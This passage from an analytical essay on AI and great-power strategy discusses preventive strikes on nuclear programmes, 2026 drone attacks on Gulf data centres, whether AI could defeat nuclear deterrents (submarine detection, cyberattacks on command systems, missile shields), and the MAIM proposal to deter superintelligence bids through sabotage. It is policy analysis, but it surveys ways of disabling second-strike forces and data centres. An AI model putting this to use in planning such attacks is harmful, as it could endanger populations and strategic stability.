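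Syria is the only one of these three cases in which a single strike seems to have ended the effort. Attacks usually delay a programme by a few months or years, which would be worth much less than the 70 used for A in the earlier example. In AI, a delay of a year or two could be worth more if the attacker used the time to overtake the leader. But a second-place state that had just attacked a nuclear-armed rival would probably be preoccupied with the rival's response.

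### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and tested what made this more likely. They argue that states attack when they feel highly threatened by a particular country getting the bomb. They expected the threat to seem greatest when the two countries had fought before or had conflicting foreign policies, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

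Past violent conflict has a coefficient of 2.845 in Fuhrmann and Kreps's main results, with a standard error of 1.006. A positive coefficient means that an attack, or serious planning for one, is more likely. The effect is statistically significant at the 1 percent level, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. A team led by Fox reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same figures, according to a record of the reproduction. Because the team used the original data and code, the match rules out a calculation error but does not show whether the result would hold under different assumptions.

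More surprisingly, the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they see a nuclear programme as a serious enough threat. This seems to count against deterrence in the AI race, but there are three reasons for caution.

The study covers targets without nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter attackers was conventional. Many of the attacks also took place during wars, as with the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of the Iranian reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. A country already under attack has less to fear from retaliation. Finally, counting strikes together with plans for strikes can hide the effect of deterrence. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but held back,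 partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. If a dataset includes that as a considered attack, a success for deterrence looks like evidence of willingness to strike.

### Weaker states and stronger targets

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. In most of the cases discussed here, the attacker was much stronger than its target. Israel was stronger than Iraq and Syria, the United States and Israel were stronger than Iran, and the two superpowers that considered attacking China were far stronger than it was. Iran and Iraq, which bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, were closer to equals. The case that matters for AI is a weaker state attacking a stronger one. The closest example came in 1991, when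 Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed, though Iraq was already losing a war.

No weaker state has made a peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed leader. This may be because weaker states feared retaliation, or because none was desperate enough. The Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1960 could expect to have their own bombs within a few years. A second-place state that saw no prospect of catching up in AI would be in a different position, so past strikes on nuclear programmes are a better guide to how a leader might protect its monopoly than to how such a rival might behave.

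Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is the best-known example of a weaker state striking a stronger one because it expected its position to get worse. Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of America's. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about four fifths of its oil from the United States and had reserves for two years at most.

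The naval balance was also about to shift against Japan. In 1940 Congress had voted to expand the American fleet by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated that their own fleet, then about 70 percent the size of the American one, would fall to 30 percent by 1944. Few of them expected to defeat the United States outright. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. The Japanese government hoped that quick conquests would persuade Washington to accept a negotiated peace.

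A state that thinks attacking is a poor option may therefore still attack if waiting looks worse. In the earlier numerical example, a second-place state with an attack worth only 10 would still wait when q was 0.9 and it had no trust in the leader. If N then fell from 100 to 50, waiting would be worth 5, and the state would attack. The oil embargo similarly made waiting worse for Japan. American controls on the sale of AI chips to China are milder, since they slow the growth of an industry without threatening to bring the country to a halt, but China might see a much tighter blockade as that kind of threat.

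In November 1941 American officials drafted a three-month truce that would have given Japan a reason to wait by restoring some oil if it withdrew from southern Indochina, but they never presented it. Nobody knows whether Japan would have accepted, or whether a truce would have done more than postpone the war. Japan's leaders also did not face nuclear retaliation. They could imagine losing the war with most of their country intact, which would be a much less reasonable hope for a state attacking the United States today.

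### Data centres in the Iran war

The war with Iran brought the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud company's data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli strikes began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati network went offline. Kahn's (2026) *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* reported that the attacks affected services including banking and payments.

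Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In July they fired on Amazon's site in Bahrain again, in reprisal for an alleged American attack on a nuclear plant under construction, and claimed to have destroyed it. But Amazon had moved its operations off the site in early April, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (CNN, 2026) reports that by August Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres between them, one of them in Iran.

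In September the Amazon sites in both countries were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently. An insurance executive told CNN that there was little anyone could do to harden such buildings against bombs and drones. Cloud companies rely instead on spare capacity elsewhere, so customers can usually move their work to another site.

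These attacks are evidence that a data centre is cheap to disable and slow to repair. They are much weaker evidence about whether a rival could stop a leading AI project. American companies train their most advanced models mainly in the United States, and an attacker would have to disable many sites there at once to prevent the work from moving. Iran was also already at war when it attacked, so it had less to lose than a state breaking a peace. Its stated reason for striking Amazon was the company's support for American military intelligence, and the attacks also served its wider strategy of causing economic pain. Iran therefore had reasons to attack whether or not it believed that American AI was about to become unbeatable.

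The attacks complicate one way of sharing the benefits of AI, building data centres in other countries. According to CNN, six Gulf states have promised the United States AI investments worth over $2 trillion, under terms that require them to drop comparable Chinese technology. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made the data centres a loyalty test and then also used them for military purposes, which made them targets. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge new complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had still not signed a lease. A leader that shares computing power this way gives its enemies a valuable target outside its own territory, and the host country bears much of the risk.

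## Whether AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent

Israel and the United States have only bombed the nuclear programmes of states without nuclear weapons. China, the state most likely to be second in AI, has roughly 600 warheads. A working arsenal could keep D, what the second-place state gets if the leader breaks its promises, high enough for that state to wait even if it doesn't trust the leader at all. How much reassurance it needs therefore depends on whether the leader's AI could make the arsenal useless.

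### How complete the advantage would have to be

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote *Situational Awareness*, thinks AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his prediction that the military advantage from AI would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects superintelligent systems to use sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them, according to the summary in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025).

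Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more careful in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They accept that some AI-designed weapons, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, could bring sweeping advantages without cancelling that country's nuclear deterrent. They worry more about a "strategic monopoly" that would upend the nuclear balance, and suggest that its owner might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spanish cities, so the comparison doesn't show how a strategic monopoly would overcome a nuclear deterrent.

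Drawing on a forthcoming analysis by Coates, Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a decisive advantage would require the leader to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. Many difficult technical conditions would have to be met at once. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to be enough.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how close to certainty an attacker has to get. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, R the damage from retaliation if it fails, c the cost of the strike and V the value of winning. Striking pays only if

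**V > [c + (1 − π)R] / π**

Suppose that c is 10 and R is 1,000. For an attack to make sense, victory has to be worth more than 1,020 if the chance of success is 50 percent, more than 122 if it is 90 percent, and just over 20 if it is 99 percent. An attacker that valued victory at 100 would therefore hold back even with a 90 percent chance of success. The paper nevertheless predicts pre-emption in the AI race because it assumes that the winner will dominate absolutely and that the loser will have no second strike, an assumption that needs technical support.

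Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the technical question in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The end of mutual assured destruction?", and discussed it at length in an 80,000 Hours interview. They see three ways the leading power could cancel a rival's deterrent: destroy the whole arsenal, cut the links between commanders and weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

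### Finding every weapon

Missile submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Attackers must rely on sound, which the ocean distorts and growing ship traffic helps drown out. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Each may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to sink all of them at nearly the same moment. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of sinking each of twelve submarines, it would have only a 54 percent chance of sinking them all.

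Winter-Levy describes how AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from radar satellites that pick up wakes on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a leader in AI could afford enough satellites to sweep the oceans almost continuously. Some would carry lasers able to detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Pimpale admits that satellites would provide only temporary sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. Present drones lack the endurance and autonomy to do this.

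The defender has many countermeasures. It can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or send out drones that mimic one. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors help protect them. In his RAND chapter, Fearon repeats a suggestion that worried governments could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of any enemy navy.

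Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. But Pruet and colleagues imagine undersea sensing advancing ten times faster, which would fit 20 years of progress into two. If that acceleration began in 2030, then by 2040 sensing would have reached the level otherwise expected fifty years after the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines retires, and that submarine would not yet have made its first deployment.

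They offer this as a way to think about the pace of science, without predicting it. One possible route is AI-assisted research on superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. A navy would also have to build huge numbers of the detectors and place some in waters the rival patrols.

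China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks, which hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. The radar satellites that Pimpale proposes for finding submarines could look for these trucks too. But a single sighting is not enough, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a truck travelling at 40 km/h can cover 20 km in that time. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine 2,000 km away could arrive in ten minutes, which would give the truck time to cover only about 7 km. The attacker would still need to track every launcher until impact and tell it apart from any dummies.

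Accurate warheads can destroy missile silos, which don't move, but a government that detects incoming missiles can fire its own before they land. Pimpale thinks an attacker could shorten the warning time and use cyberattacks to confuse the warning system. The attacker would have to do this while also sinking the submarines and hitting the trucks that carry missiles, since an early mistake with any of them could alert the rest.

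### Cutting commanders off from their weapons

Luisa Rodriguez, the interview's host, says in her summary that cyberattack may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles, but malware could get into the digital networks that connect it to nuclear forces. Current AI is also most obviously relevant to this method, because the strongest American models are already good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

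Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons themselves are not networked and can work with very old technology. The first atomic bombs contained no computers. The systems that transmit launch orders are more exposed, but Fearon expects any damage to them to be temporary. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back, and would again have to find everything. Malware that broke the weapons might do more lasting harm, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian centrifuges.

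A defender can disconnect more of its systems from outside networks and protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. It can also arrange to retaliate without new orders. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that delegates launch authority if a strike silences the leadership. The Modern War Institute essay notes that North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

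Such arrangements are hard for a hacker to defeat from a distance, but some of them make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib raise a more extreme possibility: a weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place, risking a nuclear winter that would harm everyone. Missile defences would not help because no missile would need to fly. AI might therefore make deterrence much more dangerous without cancelling it.

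### Shooting down what survives

An attacker with a good missile shield would not need to destroy every enemy weapon in its first strike, because the shield could intercept the few that survived. The obstacle has been cost. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, which would let a country overwhelm its rival's shield for a tenth of what the shield costs. He expects AI to cut the leader's costs of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and a rival without comparable AI to keep paying the old prices.

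The numbers don't quite support his conclusion. In his example the interceptor's price drops from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. A much richer leader could still win if interceptors and missiles cost the same, but it would have to spend far more than its rival, especially if each missile carried cheap decoys.

Even the tenfold cut is uncertain. Pimpale finds that the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development, and another 21 or 22 percent to administration and sales. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from production. Some of it might, because the star tracker that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000,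 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Pimpale's shield would consist of tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States is already pursuing space-based interceptors through its Golden Dome programme. But interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so only a fraction of them would be near the launch sites at any moment, and a rival could fire many missiles from one area at once.

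Fearon considers a near-perfect shield even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and a rival could also attack without missiles. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Fearon doubts that AI could detect every such attempt.

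Hiding nuclear bombs in a rival's cities would be extremely dangerous, and their discovery might start a war. But a leading power considering an attack would have to allow for the possibility that bombs were hidden in its own cities.

### Why nobody could be sure of the strike

Fearon compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, nobody can plan against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work immediately. He asks instead what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

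One reason to doubt that AI could cancel a rival's deterrent is that it could not predict choices made at random. If a commander picks patrol routes or methods of attack by tossing a coin in private, the opponent has no pattern to learn. In theory, enough information about the coin and the hand would reveal the result, but the opponent doesn't have that information, and more computing power would not supply it.

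Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions. It would happen once, against an enemy trying to hide, and thousands of sensors, missiles and human decisions would have to work together. A national air traffic system is also complicated, but it runs every day, so engineers can correct its faults. An AI system might estimate a 99 percent chance of a successful strike, but there would be no record of similar strikes to check that figure against. AI could therefore raise π in the formula above without giving anyone a trustworthy estimate of it. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe a report that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

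A system that had been right about everything else for years might earn more trust than Fearon allows. Presidents do order operations that nobody has fully tested, although failure in those has not meant losing several cities.

RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. His argument, which Fearon summarises, concerns sensor fusion, which means working out which readings from different sensors come from the same object. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are more than 10³⁶ ways to match up the readings, and decoys add many more. Drawing on theoretical computer science, Geist argues that no computer could solve the version of this problem needed for a disarming strike, and he doubts that even quantum computers would help.

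Results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and militaries already get useful approximate answers from sensor fusion. Geist's argument is most convincing when the defender can make the problem as hard as possible, for example by adding decoys. He also expects AI to help with deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", which would help preserve deterrence.

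### What AI's progress in 2026 changes

In 2026, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and they do a growing share of AI research. This removes one reason for doubting Aschenbrenner. In February, Pruet and colleagues could still contrast a warning that AI might slow science down with the Microsoft chief executive's hope of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, but that warning is now hard to defend in mathematics.

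But mathematics is unusually easy for AI to practise, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the history of deep learning that it can solve any problem on which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. The United States can measure success on parts of a disarming strike, by testing new detectors on its own submarines and new cyberattacks on copies of a rival's software, but not on the whole operation. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that the parts will improve quickly, but much weaker evidence that a leader could rely on all of them to work at once.

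The leader would also have to build thousands of satellites and interceptors and put them into orbit. A rival would see the launches and have time to add decoys and submarines, or to attack out of fear.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived because technology moved slowly enough for each side to protect its forces. If the United States had had fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been tempted to strike first. Automated military research might open a similar gap within a few years. China is in a better position than the Soviet Union was then, because it already has silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and its AI developers are only months behind. These advantages would be much less reassuring if AI advanced in an abrupt jump that Chinese developers could not copy.

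### What a surviving arsenal protects

Fearon uses North Korea as an example of a weak state protected by its nuclear arsenal. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its arsenal. Winter-Levy makes the same point about Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's.

Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a major conflict resembled a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side could expect to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for example, presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. Explosive economic growth would not change that,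 so the leading power could become vastly richer and still be unable to dictate terms on matters its rival considered vital.

A country that leads in AI could probably get its way more often on lesser matters. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival. A leader with superior AI-controlled forces might win most proxy wars and disputes over distant territory. China, for example, could keep its mainland safe but lose influence in the South China Sea and any chance of taking Taiwan.

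Whether a rival could tolerate that outcome depends on its leaders. A Chinese leadership that thought losing Taiwan would end its rule might put a low value on D, even with all its missiles intact. So the leading power might still need to offer reassurance even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

### When a false belief is enough

The second-place state would decide based on its own estimates, which might be badly wrong. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, even though it was a private company's achievement. A dramatic result in submarine detection or cyberattack would be much easier to interpret that way.

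Fear of a disarming weapon could make nuclear forces more dangerous well before anybody built one. Pimpale expects worried governments to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how this could lead them to treat ambiguous signals as signs of an attack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer report five incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. The World Economic Forum (2018) retold that story and quoted a RAND nuclear specialist who feared AI could give leaders "itchier trigger fingers" by convincing them they would lose if they hesitated. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that states confident of their ability to retaliate have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

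Cold War history is somewhat reassuring, because the Soviet Union did not attack when the United States threatened its deterrent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often able to track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to build a shield against Soviet missiles. Moscow took both threats seriously, but it responded with quieter submarines, patrols closer to home and plans to overwhelm the shield. Fearon likewise thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

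The Soviet Union, however, could hope to restore its deterrent. A second-place state that believed Pimpale's argument about costs would expect every new submarine or silo to leave it further behind. American officials could encourage that belief by boasting about AI wonder weapons, which the Modern War Institute essay advises against. They would also find it hard to correct, because a leading state that really was close to being able to disarm its rival would deny it too. China could learn something by trying to find its own submarines, but American methods might be better.

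Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than what the technology can do. Under the condition for peace, in the earlier example with q at 0.9, the second-place state would wait only if its trust in the leader was at least 11 percent with D at 60, or 56 percent with D at zero. If its trust is between those levels, a mistaken report that its arsenal is about to become useless could lead it to attack, just as an accurate one would.

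## Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

A second-place state that no longer trusted its nuclear arsenal to protect it could try to stop the leader's AI directly. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of such sabotage would deter states from making a bid for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive, but most of the debate since then has been about MAIM.

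### From espionage to missile strikes

The proposal starts with a government watching a rival approach superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The watching government has a reason to act in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which is more likely.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such a government to begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage of an AI project. If that failed, the government might turn to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Leading AI projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of chips in huge buildings that are hard to put underground. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that security at most AI laboratories is lax,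 and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A government tempted to race ahead alone would therefore expect to lose its project to sabotage before finishing it. If every government reasoned this way, all of them could keep developing AI, but none would rush to build superintelligence.

The paper recommends several ways to keep this stalemate from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they considered intolerable and how they might respond, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger attack. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also monitor one another's projects through inspections as well as spying, partly to avoid attacking a data centre that only runs consumer services.

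The main red line, meaning a development that would justify sabotage, is an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI assists people.

### Whether MAIM already exists

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the default that states are already in, whether or not they realize it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece by the proposal's authors, says more cautiously that MAIM "will become the default regime". *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states maintain MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper doesn't clearly separate its prediction from its recommendation.

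One defender of MAIM, replying under their article, agreed that the paper could have been clearer. In this reader's version, the paper claims as fact that states can already spy on and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, and would have a motive to do so if a rival pulled far ahead. It recommends keeping such projects vulnerable even if the technology changes. States might, for example, agree to keep their computing power in a few large sites after they no longer needed to.

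The claim about capability is easier to support than the one about motive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND found little sign by early 2026 that either government was thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. A threat of sabotage will not deter the leader when its rival has never made one and the leader does not expect one.

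### Compared with mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War term for the superpowers' mutual vulnerability.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When a state carries out the threat | After the other side attacks | Before the other side finishes its AI system |
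| What the victim loses | Its cities | An AI project, perhaps only for months |
| Chance that the action works | Very high | Unknown |
| What the victim can do next | Very little | Rebuild, move the work elsewhere or retaliate |

Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear deterrence worked because an attack would be unmistakable, the victim would know who had launched it, and enough weapons would survive to retaliate. They find most of these conditions missing or doubtful in AI.

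Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM relies on pre-emption and so does not need a retaliatory force that can survive an attack. They add that the rival does not have to know who sabotaged its project, since the project has failed either way. But they also want small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous act is a poor warning, because the rival may blame the wrong country or assume that its own engineers made a mistake.

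Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. MAD gave neither superpower a reason to strike first, while MAIM depends on a standing threat of a first strike. MAIM also encourages haste, because a leader that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block all later attacks. Its rivals would therefore want to strike early, and the leader would want to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, an example of pre-emption that states already practise. They wrote before the second war with Iran, and the comparison now helps their critics more than it helps them. Their goal for MAIM is still easier than MAD's, which was to prevent nuclear war indefinitely. MAIM would have to last only some years, until governments could build a system with reliable verification.

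### Whether the threat would stop the leader

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter the country leading the AI race. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that stopping voluntarily "would entail essentially the same costs" as being attacked, because the country loses its AI programme either way.

The leader's choice can be written as an inequality. Let m be the chance that sabotage stops the project, W the value of winning the race, L what the leader has left after successful sabotage, and P what it gets by holding back. Racing pays if

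**(1 − m)W + mL > P**

Suppose that W is 100 and P is 50. If L is also 50, as the RAND objection implies, the leader does better by racing unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Even with a 95 percent chance of losing the project, racing is worth 52.5. If an attack also did wider damage and cut L to 20, the threat would deter the leader once m reached 0.63.

A better reward for holding back would also help. If P rose to 70 while L stayed at 20, sabotage would need only a 38 percent chance of success to deter the leader. The rival could raise P by slowing down too. Delaney, in a paper for IAPS, expects that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI if it feared superintelligence enough to attack over it.

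Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a leader determined to race. The leader would have to divert money from research to protection, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is a much weaker claim than that MAIM would deter the leader, and the next steps might include war.

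The threat is also less mutual than the name suggests. A second-place state that expected to lose the race might sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's, since that would leave the two countries level. So the leader could not protect its data centres just by threatening to sabotage the rival's. Russia would have even less to lose than China. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's best models.

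So the leader would have to deter sabotage by threatening something other than the rival's AI. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think this could make China's threat of sabotage hard to believe, because Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

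Starting with small attacks would make a threat more believable. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might dismiss another one. It would find a series of increasingly serious cyberattacks harder to dismiss. But each attack would give the leader time to improve its defences, so this approach is better suited to opening negotiations than to stopping a project that is nearly finished.

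### Judging how close a rival is

A state has to notice a bid for superintelligence before it can stop it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four difficulties in detecting one.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but they may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold wants spies to also track new algorithms and model designs, and more efficient ways of learning from data.

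Intelligence agencies might also fail to confirm a breakthrough in time, either because it came too quickly or because it could come from any of a dozen or more laboratories, some spread over several sites. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress, or to spread false information that made its AI look weaker. Finally, the spying itself could raise tensions, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too.

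Because of these difficulties, a state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and concluding that China is about to pull ahead.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a bid for superintelligence in a given year, and that an intelligence agency would detect 90 percent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would then be correct. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever an agency is looking for something rare.

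Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the uncertainty comes from poor visibility. But a state committed to attacking before its rival finishes has less time to wait for better evidence, so the same uncertainty does more harm under MAIM. Their stronger point is that MAIM gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would reduce false alarms. That would help only if the inspections began before the first serious scare.

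### Drawing a line across gradual progress

A nuclear explosion is an obvious event, but AI improves in small steps. A leading power could use what strategists call salami slicing, adding computing power and automating its research so gradually that no single step seemed to justify a war.

The paper's red line has the same problem. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and nothing obvious happens when the last human researcher stops making a difference. A company could also keep a few people nominally in charge and deny that its research was fully autonomous. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, even recognising superintelligence could take time, especially if it did not look much like human intelligence.

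David Abecassis, another critic, fears that AI could go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They add that monitoring would let states set earlier limits if automated research came too late to serve as a warning.

They also say deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO countries to shoot, but it would probably take more risks if it knew they would never shoot.

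Both examples involve hostile acts that the target would notice and resent. Training a larger model is an ordinary commercial activity, and the company doing it may not think of itself as threatening anyone. A vague limit works less well when the other side doesn't know it is approaching one. Governments would first have to agree that some kinds of AI research are threatening, even if they left the exact limit open. Hendrycks and Khoja think such norms can change quickly, and observe that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

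### Whether to protect the data centres

The leader could respond to the threat by spreading its training over many sites, moving it underground or keeping spare capacity. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader could rebuild what an attacker destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting a leading project against every kind of attack would take so much time and effort that its owner might fall behind. Delaney adds that China might not need to destroy anything. If it tampered with American models, or merely claimed it had, the US armed forces might not risk relying on them.

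MAIM's supporters want the leader to avoid protecting its AI so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller recommend almost the opposite, which is to make the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr also wants data centres that can survive an attack, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

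The two strategies affect different parts of the condition for peace. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that N is 100, D is 0 and the second-place state has no trust in the leader. It waits if 100(1 − q) is at least A.

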